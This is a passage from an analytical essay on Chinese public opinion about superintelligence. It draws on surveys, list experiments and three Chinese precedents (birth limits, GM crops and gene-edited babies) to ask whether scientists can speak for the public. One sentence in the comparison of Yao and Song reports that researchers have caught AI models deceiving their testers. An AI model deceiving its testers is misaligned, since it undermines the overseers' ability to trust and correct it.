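Many respondents must have held both of the first two views. The percentages for all respondents add up to 145, so if nearly everyone answered both questions, at least 45% wanted strong AI and also thought it put human existence at risk. Among the 63 experts, 49 favoured development and 44 saw an existential risk, so at least 30 must have held both views.

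This is more consistent than it sounds. Since 69% expected people and strong AI could live in harmony, many of those who saw an existential risk presumably meant that strong AI might destroy humanity, not that it probably would. The results also don't separate people who wanted strong AI as soon as possible from people who would wait until it was safe, so Yao could have answered yes in 2021 and signed the Statement on Superintelligence four years later without changing his mind.

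Zeng and Sun nevertheless concluded that most of their respondents would not want anyone to prevent strong AI. They published this in March 2023, the same month Zeng signed the letter calling for a six-month pause. His signature was consistent with that finding, because a pause is much less than prevention. But a campaigner who cited it as proof that China opposes superintelligence would be ignoring Zeng's survey data.

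The experts with honours answered much like everybody else. Even a random sample that small would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so the differences in the table mean very little. Answers varied more by field. People who worked in AI were more optimistic about strong AI than people in other fields, and less likely to see an existential risk. Scholars in the humanities and social sciences were the least keen on development, although 35 of the 55 who took part still favoured it.

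If this pattern holds more widely, an ordinary Chinese AI researcher would understate the public's worry about strong AI. A scientist who signs a call for a ban might overstate the public's support for one. The survey gives some support to the signatories' claim that the danger is real, since most respondents agreed with it, but much less to the idea that Chinese people want a ban.

The 397 people in other professions are the closest group here to a general public, but they don't represent it well. They chose to fill in a questionnaire about strong AI that they had come across, perhaps often because a friend had sent it. The answers are also old. Most respondents doubted that strong AI would arrive before 2050, and only three of the experts thought AI could reach human level by 2030. It is easier to favour a technology that seems decades away. Now that a leading Chinese company wants its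 next model to train itself, the same people might answer differently.

In their own words, respondents worried most that strong AI would be uncontrollable, but many also mentioned unemployment and a wider gap between rich and poor. Zeng and Sun wrote that all of society needed to help explore the ethical questions, because they concern humanity's future.

### The American poll published with the Statement

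The Future of Life Institute's poll of American adults shows how much more a precise question can reveal. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the pollster's full report, describes 2,000 interviews from 29 September to 5 October 2025. The firm recruited respondents by text message and through an online panel, and weighted the answers to match the national population. It described "superhuman AI" to respondents as systems that significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks. It told them that such systems might arrive within months or even weeks of expert-level AI, and that supporters promised enormous benefits while critics warned of extreme risks.

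Respondents could then choose between conditions for developing superhuman AI. Thirty per cent thought nobody should ever develop it, and another 34% would allow it only after confirmation that people could control it and make it safe, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. Bryson Gillette describes these two groups, 64% in total, as "not bought in". It counts 16% as "bought in", because they wanted development to proceed through normal business processes or as quickly as possible, and another 16% as ambiguous.

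The 34% of Americans who wanted safety first could have answered Zeng and Sun's simpler question either way. If the ambiguous group had all said yes, support for development would have been 32% if the cautious group said no and 66% if it said yes, with no change in anyone's opinion. The wording could therefore explain much of the apparent gap between the 77% in China who favoured strong AI and the 16% of Americans who were bought in. It probably doesn't explain all of it, since even the most generous reading of the American answers falls short of 77%, but the surveys also differ in date, definition and type of respondent.

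Americans had mixed feelings too. Two thirds considered solving major scientific problems a good reason to develop superhuman AI, and the same share considered possible human extinction a good reason not to. Frequent users were less worried about AI, but only 39% of daily users supported unrestricted development of advanced AI, compared with 52% of people who worked on AI or machine learning. Heavy use does not amount to agreement in the United States, so there is little reason to assume that it does in China.

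About half of Americans wanted scientific organisations, either international or independent, to determine whether and how to develop advanced AI, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). This is probably the poll's most helpful result for anyone who wants experts to stand in for the public, but it cannot give Chinese scientists a mandate because the respondents were American. If a good survey found that most Chinese people wanted scientists to decide, the scientists would have something like a mandate, though it would belong to scientific organisations and not to individual professors who signed a statement.

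Campaigners can overstate the results of even a good poll. Hardin records that Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said at the launch that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The other 5% wanted development as quickly as possible. Tegmark therefore counted as opponents of a race everyone who was unsure and some 11% who were content with normal business processes, even though those processes arguably started the race.

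But critics can check Tegmark's claim against the pollster's published results and similar polls by other firms. The institute cites a YouGov poll from March 2025 in which 37% of Americans were concerned that AI could end the human race, and a Quinnipiac poll from April in which 44% expected AI to do more harm than good and 38% expected the opposite. These polls make it harder to dismiss the institute's result as something a campaign group bought. They also show American opinion as less lopsided than Tegmark did.

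### Preference falsification and list experiments

A Chinese respondent who is asked whether the government should stop an AI project may wonder who else will see the answer, while an American has little to fear from saying yes. Such pressure can lead people to state in public an opinion that differs from their private one, which the economist Timur Kuran named preference falsification. He used the idea to explain how Communist governments that had looked secure could collapse so quickly.

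Researchers can reduce some of the pressure with a list experiment, which collects opinions without revealing what any one person thinks. In 2018 Nicholson and Huang asked one group of Chinese internet users how many of the following they trusted: neighbours, schoolmates or colleagues, drug users, and the police. A second group saw the same list with the central government added. Respondents gave only a number, so nobody could tell whether a person who answered "three" trusted the government.

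The researchers assigned people to the groups at random, so the groups should be alike on average, and any difference in their average answers should come from the extra item. For example, if the first group trusted an average of 2.10 items and the second trusted 2.87 (both figures are invented), the difference of 0.77 would mean that about 77% of people trusted the central government. Nicholson and Huang's actual estimate was also about 77%. When they asked directly, 90% said they trusted it, so about 14% of respondents had apparently claimed trust they did not feel.

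Robinson and Tannenberg (2018) found larger gaps in *Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States*. In their four list experiments on standard questions about support for the Chinese government, people overstated their support by 16 to 22 percentage points. In the version published in 2019, the gap for confidence in the central government was 25 points, according to Nicholson and Huang. A gap of that size would reduce a 90% result from direct questioning to 65%.

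In June and November 2020, political scientists used the method to measure support for the Communist Party in two online surveys of about 2,000 people each. They set quotas so that respondents would match the census on age, gender, income and province. When asked directly, more than 90% said they supported the Party. Estimates from the list experiments were between 50% and 70%. Some respondents may still have worried that the authorities were watching online, so even the lower figures could be too high.

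| Opinion | Year | Asked directly | List experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts local government | 2018 | 72% | 67% |
| Trusts the central government | 2018 | 90% | 77% |
| Supports removing the president's term limit | 2018 | 60% | 37% |
| Supports Xi's leadership | 2020 | 94% | 65–70% |
| Thinks China's system of government is best | 2020 | 86% | Just over 50% |

A face-to-face survey in 2012 and 2013 found only a small gap, with people overstating their trust in the central government by four points. People in China may have been less fearful then. Respondents may also not have felt anonymous with an interviewer in the room, since interviewers have sometimes seen people count the items on their fingers.

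Fear may not be the only reason people overstate their support. Nicholson and Huang found that people who care more about making a good impression overstated their trust in the central government more than others did, which suggests that some were just being polite. In most of these estimates, a majority still supports the government. The experiments give reason to distrust a figure of 95%, but they don't show that Chinese people secretly oppose whatever their leaders do.

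People who hide their views may also be over-represented in online surveys. Robinson and Tannenberg found self-censorship most common among wealthy, urban, female and younger respondents. But researchers who study which political questions people decline to answer have found more reluctance among older and less well-off citizens, so the pattern is uncertain.

### How sensitive questions about AI are

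The gap depends so much on the question that subtracting 25 points from every Chinese result about AI would be a mistake. Dai (2014) ran a list experiment in Beijing and found that people censored themselves especially on fundamental political issues. Nicholson and Huang thought bike sharing harmless enough to use as an ordinary item on a list, and saying that you like a chatbot is probably about as harmless. Most people who told Ipsos or the Melbourne researchers that they were optimistic about AI probably meant it, though a few may have given the answer that seemed patriotic, because the government promotes AI as a national achievement.

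Zeng and Sun's respondents probably spoke freely as well. They were anonymous and could skip any question. 68% identified an existential risk, three years before the regulators' first governance framework warned that AI might seize control from humans. Some wrote that strong AI might enslave humanity, which a person too frightened to question official enthusiasm for AI would be unlikely to write. Even if respondents had overstated their support for strong AI by as much as people overstated their support for ending term limits, about 55% of this sample would still have favoured developing it. The survey's wording and its recruitment of respondents are bigger problems than fear.

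A question about stopping a Chinese superintelligence project would be more delicate, because objecting to the project would mean criticising a strategic programme and perhaps the leaders who had approved it. The closest comparison is China's vote in March 2018 to remove the term limit that would have ended Xi's presidency in 2023. Nicholson and Huang began their survey the following month. In the list experiment, fewer than half of the people who had directly answered "neither support nor oppose" supported the change. Some of them had apparently chosen the neutral answer to avoid saying no. A pollster asking about a superintelligence project might likewise find many people who say they have no opinion, and would be wrong to count them as content.

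For now, Chinese respondents can safely favor either speed or caution on AI, because Xi has called for both rapid innovation and keeping AI under human control. Many Chinese people have also openly distrusted genetically modified food, which suggests that official support for a technology does not always stop people from objecting to it.

That freedom could disappear if the leadership announced that China would build superintelligence. People would then be under pressure to give the one approved answer, just when their agreement was supposed to count. Researchers who asked before such a decision would get more honest answers, but to a hypothetical question. People might reasonably change their minds once they knew who would control the system and what it would do to their jobs.

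A list experiment could reduce the pressure, but its estimate would be less precise. A direct question to 2,000 people has a margin of error of about 2.2 percentage points, as in the American poll. If researchers split the same 2,000 people into two equal groups for a list experiment, and the answers in each group had a standard deviation of one item, the margin would be nearly nine points. With an estimate that 55% of Chinese people agreed to superintelligence, the range would then be 46% to 64%, which would not establish even a bare majority, let alone strong buy-in. Matching the precision of the American poll would take about 32,000 respondents. That is fewer than Gillespie and colleagues surveyed worldwide, so the cost need not be prohibitive, but the Chinese authorities would have to allow the question.

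## Three Chinese cases of expert authority: birth limits, genetically modified crops and gene-edited babies

Nobody has yet surveyed the Chinese public about superintelligence, so past decisions are the best guide to what happens when China's leaders listen to scientists without consulting the public. Around 1980 a missile scientist helped to persuade the leadership to limit most couples to one child. From 2009 plant scientists spent years trying to get genetically modified (GM) food crops into farmers' fields. In 2018 more than a hundred scientists condemned a colleague who had edited the genes of human embryos, and the state later made such work a crime.

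### Song Jian's population models

China had cut its birth rate sharply before the one-child policy began. During the 1970s the government told couples to marry later, wait at least four years between births and stop at two children in the city or three in the countryside. Local officials pressed women who exceeded the limit to have abortions. *Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy* (Whyte, Wang and Cai, 2015) reports that the total fertility rate (the number of children an average woman would have at current birth rates) fell from nearly six in 1970 to 2.7 or 2.8 at the end of the decade. At least 70% of the decline between 1970 and the time the paper was written came before the policy began.

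The leaders who took over after Mao's death in 1976 wanted income per person to grow faster, and by 1978 they were considering a limit of one child. Song Jian gave them calculations. UCI School of Social Sciences' *Of Population Projections and Projectiles* (2010) describes him as a Soviet-trained specialist in cybernetics, the control of machine systems, and a protégé of Mao's trusted science adviser Qian Xuesen. On a trip abroad, Song had come across *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report for the Club of Rome which warned that a growing population would exhaust the world's resources. He and his colleagues approached China's population much as an engineer guides a missile, by choosing a target and working out how to steer towards it. China already had nearly a billion people, and their target was 700 million or fewer by about 2080, which would require women to have close to one child each.

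The group also calculated that, without drastic limits, China would have 4.3 billion people by 2080 if women had three children each for the next hundred years. *Is Demography Just a Numerical Exercise?* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2018) attributes this figure to an implausible fertility rate and a very long time span.

The result depends heavily on that rate, as a rough calculation shows. A population replaces itself at about 2.1 children per woman. At three children, each generation is about 1.43 times as large as the last (3/2.1), so after four generations, roughly a century, the population is about 4.2 times its original size. At 2.7 children, the lower estimate of China's actual rate when Song was working, it grows to only about 2.7 times its original size. Fertility had also more than halved in the previous ten years, and Song's projection assumed no further decline for the next hundred.

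In December 1979, specialists debated three proposals at a conference in Chengdu that *The Experiment of Eight Million People* (Riley, 2017) describes as pivotal. Liu Zheng wanted to forbid third births and strongly encourage couples to have only one child. Liang Zhongtang, a self-taught demographer from a provincial Party school, wanted a stricter version of the existing policy, with late marriage and two births spaced far apart. Song wanted a one-child limit for everybody. Liang had made his projections by hand, while Song had one of the few computers in China. Liang told Marketplace (2010) that Song could calculate a century of population figures within an hour, and that a senior family planning official was absorbed by the demonstration. Liang guessed then that the leaders would accept Song's methods.

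Liang's own speech met with silence, according to Sixth Tone's *Pioneer of Two-Child Policy Ignored for Three Decades*. In September 1980 the Party's Central Committee announced the one-child policy in an open letter.

Scholars disagree about how much Song's models mattered. The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh has made the best-known case that they were decisive. *Missile Science, Population Science* (2005) argues that Song used the resources and prestige of defence science to convince the leaders that his solution was "the only way out". Her later book, *Just One Child*, adds that the leadership needed to embrace science to survive politically after Mao. Whyte, Wang and Cai give Song a smaller part, because they think the leaders already wanted tighter limits and found in his projections a "ready and purportedly scientific rationale". The dates favour this view, since two senior leaders,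 Chen Muhua and Li Xiannian, were promoting a one-child limit in speeches in the spring of 1979, before the Chengdu conference. But Song could still have made the policy stricter and harder to oppose, because an opponent had to dispute calculations that almost nobody else in China could repeat.

Both views are discouraging for anyone who wants experts to substitute for the public. In Greenhalgh's view, a few admired scientists can lead a government into a disastrous policy, while in the other view, a government can find admired scientists to justify a policy it already wants.

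### What the models left out

Song's models dealt with the number of people and included little about how they lived. A farmer could have told his group about most of the problems with a one-child limit. Liang had warned in the late 1970s that such a limit would produce an ageing population and a shortage of workers, and that one adult might eventually have to support two parents and four grandparents. He also thought it unrealistic to expect every farming family to stop at one child. Riley explains that rural reforms soon made this even harder, because the new way of distributing land favoured families with more workers. Many couples also wanted a son, and some places eventually had 145 newborn boys for every 100 girls.

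Many families would not comply willingly, so officials used force. In 1983 alone, medical workers carried out 14.4 million abortions, 20.7 million sterilisations and 17.8 million insertions of intrauterine devices. Whyte writes in *The True History of China's Disastrous One-Child Policy* (2015) that many of these were "anything but voluntary". Liang told Marketplace that he could not forget the eyes of a woman on the table before a forced abortion, who seemed to be asking him why this was happening.

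The policy did not reduce births much at first. Fertility rebounded after 1980, partly because a new marriage law let people marry younger, and was higher in 1990 than when the policy began. Whyte cites research from soon after the launch that found a two-child limit with a minimum marriage age of 25 could have met the official target of fewer than 1.2 billion people in 2000. Liang, an expert with less prestige and no computer, had proposed something close to this in Chengdu, so better advice was available at the time.

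### Changing the one-child policy

Ordinary people did force some changes. After widespread anger at the 1983 sterilisation campaign, the leadership replaced the minister responsible and in 1984 listed 14 situations in which couples could have a second child. Most rural provinces later allowed a second birth if the first child was a girl. Officials called this approach "opening a small hole to close a big hole", meaning that a few exceptions would prevent mass disobedience. Villagers won these exceptions by making the policy too difficult to enforce, but by then millions of people had been sterilised.

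Liang also got a hearing, but four years late. He wrote to the authorities in early 1984, and his report reached Premier Zhao Ziyang and the Party's general secretary, Hu Yaobang, who let him try a two-child policy in Yicheng, a county in Shanxi province. By 2000, Liang said, Yicheng's birth rate was below the national average. Despite this evidence, the government kept the national limit for another fifteen years. It had made birth planning a "basic national policy" in 1982, which put the policy's fundamentals beyond criticism.

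Most of the country's leading demographers eventually turned against the policy. In April 2004, 16 of them submitted a proposal to let all couples have two children, but kept it out of the press to avoid seeming to challenge the government. The following year, officials moved a meeting on the subject from the family planning commission's headquarters to a distant suburb, and the coverage they had promised in the Party press never appeared. As late as 2007, Song, by then a former state councillor, intervened personally to keep the limits in place. A second proposal, in 2009, had 26 signatories, who released it to the public. The third attempt, in 2015, worked after Peng Peiyun, a former family planning minister, made sure it reached Xi Jinping and Premier Li Keqiang, according to several people Riley interviewed. The Party announced a two-child policy that October.

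The commission, which employed more than half a million people by 2005, had an interest in continuing. In May 2006 its minister wrote in *Qiushi* that China's birth limits had prevented 400 million births, attributing the figure to "a study by experts". Wang and colleagues traced the claim to a study that the commission's predecessor had sponsored and one of its former vice ministers had led. The researchers had drawn a straight line through China's birth rate from 1950 to 1970, extended it to 1998 and counted the gap between the line and the actual birth rate as prevented births. This method put the 1998 birth rate without limits at 28.4 per thousand people. In 16 countries that had started with similar birth rates and had no compulsory limits, the average birth rate had fallen to 22 per thousand by 1998.

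Public opinion had so little influence that a defender of the one-child policy could use it as an argument against relaxing the policy. According to Marketplace's *It has to be kept unchanged at this time* (2010), the commission's own survey found that 35% of women supported the one-child policy, 57% preferred a two-child policy and about 6% wanted more than two children. The defender cited these figures as proof that births would surge if the government relaxed the rules. When the government partly relaxed them in 2013, officials expected one to two million extra births a year, but there were fewer than half a million.

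The 1980 open letter presented the one-child policy as a measure for about 30 years, and the policy lasted 35. In *The End of China's One-Child Policy*, Wang Feng, Gu and Cai (2016) argue that it ended at least a decade too late and blame part of the academic community for misinforming policymakers.

### Genetically modified crops

Chinese farmers have grown GM cotton since the late 1990s without much public protest, but GM rice, which people would eat every day, provoked a long national argument. In August 2009 the agriculture ministry issued biosafety certificates for two types of rice that make a protein poisonous to insect pests, and for a type of animal-feed maize with an enzyme that helps pigs and chickens absorb phosphorus. The certificates meant that the ministry's expert advisers considered the crops safe, but farmers could not plant them commercially without further approvals, which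 the government did not give.

Scientists lobbied hard for those approvals. In 2013, 61 members of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Chinese Academy of Engineering, the country's most prestigious scientific bodies, asked the national leadership to allow commercial planting of GM rice as soon as possible. The leaders didn't act on the request, although far more eminent Chinese scientists had signed it than have signed any endorsement of limits on AI.

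The opponents had prominent supporters too. A retired general, Peng Guangqian, warned in the *Global Times* that GM staple foods might threaten national security, and Cui Yongyuan, a former presenter on state television, made a documentary against GM food. Opposing the crops was relatively safe because critics could sound patriotic when foreign companies owned much of the technology. A scandal in 2012 also damaged trust in the scientists. Researchers had fed schoolchildren in Hunan province "golden rice", engineered to provide vitamin A, without properly telling their parents that it was genetically modified. The authorities dismissed three of the officials involved.

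Cui and Shoemaker (2018), in *Public perception of genetically-modified (GM) food*, surveyed 2,063 people across all of China's provinces. About 47% had a negative view of GM food, 41% were neutral and 12% were positive. About 14% thought GM technology was a form of bioterrorism aimed at China. No good evidence supported that belief, but people could also distrust GM food for sensible reasons, such as China's food safety scandals or doubts about whether officials would enforce the rules.

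Public opposition probably explains much of the delay for rice. Xi said in December 2013 that doubts about the technology were normal, and that China should be bold in research but cautious in bringing the crops to market. He probably mentioned the doubts because they carried political weight.

Opposition explains less of the delay for maize. The maize certified in 2009 was for animals, yet farmers could not plant it either. China was also importing tens of millions of tonnes of GM soybeans a year, mostly for animal feed and cooking oil, so public distrust did not stop the government when it badly needed a crop. The government had other reasons to wait. Xi warned in the same speech against letting large foreign companies take over the GM market, and Chinese seed companies were not yet strong competitors. By the mid-2010s the state also had enormous stocks of maize and little reason to rush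 to raise yields.

These considerations changed before there was any clear sign of a change in public opinion. The trade war with the United States that began in 2018 made dependence on imported soybeans look risky, and Chinese companies now had their own GM varieties. Around the end of 2019 the ministry issued new safety certificates for maize and soybeans. In late 2023 it approved 37 varieties of GM maize and 14 of GM soybean, but no rice, and licensed companies to produce and sell the seed.

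The public had thus delayed a decision it had no formal power to block, and may have influenced which crops came first. Officials could accept the delay because imports made up the shortfall. They would be much less patient with public doubts about superintelligence if they believed an American company was about to build it.

### The gene-edited babies

He Jiankui, a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, announced in November 2018 that a woman had given birth to twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. He had tried to disable CCR5, the gene for a protein that HIV commonly uses to enter cells, to make the girls resistant to the virus. Safer ways of preventing infection already existed, and the girls may pass any unintended changes to their own children.

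A day after the news broke, 122 Chinese scientists published an open letter that called the experiment "crazy" and asked the authorities to investigate and to legislate. They also worried about damage to the reputation of Chinese science. They had no settled official line to repeat, since the People's Daily website had posted a report praising the births as a breakthrough and soon taken it down. The health authorities ordered an investigation the same day the letter appeared.

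Government rules from 2003 already forbade fertility clinics to edit embryos for reproduction, but they carried no serious criminal penalty. Investigators found He Jiankui had forged the ethical approval for the project. In December 2019 a Shenzhen court convicted him of practising medicine illegally, sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan (more than $400,000). Two colleagues received lighter sentences. The court held the trial behind closed doors because the case concerned personal privacy, so the public learned little about how the project had gone ahead.

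The legislature then closed the gap in the law. The civil code that took effect in January 2021 requires medical research on human genes and embryos to obey the law and not endanger health, violate ethics or harm the public interest. A criminal law amendment effective that March made it a crime to implant a gene-edited or cloned human embryo, with up to seven years in prison for the worst cases.

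This is the most encouraging of the three cases for Chinese scientists who want limits on AI, because scientists asked for a restriction and the state imposed one within about two years. However, the state gave up almost nothing by doing so. He Jiankui was one researcher with a small team, scientists around the world had condemned him, and no rival power was racing to produce edited children. The government might well have tightened the law without the letter, because the scandal was already embarrassing it abroad.

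The scientists may also have been stricter than the public. In a 2018 Sun Yat-sen University survey of more than 4,700 people, including some with HIV, over 60% favoured legalising gene-edited children if the purpose was to treat or prevent disease. They were answering a general question about a treatment that sounded safe, and many might have condemned what He Jiankui did. But if the scientists had claimed to speak for the public on gene editing in general, the survey would have been evidence against that claim.

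The parents' consent was defective too. The forms that couples signed for He's experiment were seriously misleading because they described the project as the development of an AIDS vaccine. The researchers who needed the couples' agreement also controlled what the couples knew about the risks. A laboratory or government seeking public consent to superintelligence would have the same advantage on a much larger scale.

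### Comparing the three decisions

| | Birth limits | GM food crops | Gene-edited babies |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the most prominent experts backed | A restriction on nearly all couples | Permission to plant | A restriction on a few researchers and clinics |
| Were dissenting experts heard? | Barely in 1979, then slowly through private channels | Yes, in a loud public argument | The condemnation was nearly unanimous |
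| Could the public resist? | Yes, by disobeying, at great personal cost | Yes, by open criticism and distrust | It had little reason to, and no direct say |
| Could the government reverse the decision? | Yes, after 35 years, but not the harm to families | Yes, it could withdraw approval, though modified genes may already have spread | Yes, it could change the law, but not the edited genes |

Experts backed both the one-child policy, which was a disaster, and the ban on implanting edited embryos, which seems to have been sensible. Both were restrictions, so who had to bear them explains the outcomes better than whether experts were restricting or permitting something. The one-child policy affected the lives of hundreds of millions of people, who could have told the experts what was wrong with it. The embryo ban mostly affects a small profession, whose members had asked for it. A ban on superintelligence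 would be closer to the embryo ban, because it would directly stop only a few laboratories.

Endorsing a limit on AI is different from agreeing to lift it. Permission to build superintelligence would also affect everyone, as the one-child policy did. Song's success is therefore most worrying as a precedent for when scientists tell the leadership that a system is safe. They might bring impressive calculations, and the leaders might already want to believe them.

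A sceptic about AI risk could argue that Andrew Yao's warning that people will be "eliminated" may deserve the same suspicion as Song's forecast, because Song also predicted a catastrophe, used models that few people could check and called for drastic limits. The resemblance is a good reason to ask Yao for evidence. But researchers in many countries can examine AI systems for themselves, and some have already caught models deceiving their testers, whereas Song's projection of 4.3 billion people depended on fertility staying constant for a century. Yao is also speaking about his own field, and Song was not. Still, nobody can test a superintelligence that does not exist yet, and estimates of the danger are much less certain than a measured birth rate.

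The one-child policy also weakens the argument that a mistaken ban on AI would be easy to correct. The family planning commission defended the policy for years after most leading demographers wanted it changed. An agency set up to enforce a ban on superintelligence could produce alarming studies to justify its budget, so someone outside the agency would have to judge when the ban should end.

Liang could criticise the one-child limit at a conference in 1979, but by 1982 the limit was a basic national policy. If China's leadership declared superintelligence a national goal, Yao and Zeng Yi might likewise be confined to private letters, and no one could tell from their public silence whether they had changed their minds.

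Three cases cannot establish how China generally makes decisions. All three are famous because something went wrong or people quarrelled, so they leave out the many times officials took good scientific advice without attracting attention. Political conditions also changed between the cases. In 1980 the country was recovering from the Cultural Revolution and had few computers or trained demographers, while critics of GM food in the 2010s could reach millions of people online. Controls on speech have since tightened, so a similar campaign might be harder to run against a technology the leadership badly wants.

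None of the three decisions endangered other countries nearly as much as superintelligence might. Chinese families suffered nearly all the harm from the one-child policy, and foreign governments could disapprove without feeling threatened. They would have far more reason to intervene over superintelligence, and the prospect of intervention might make China's leaders more cautious or convince them that they had to build superintelligence first.
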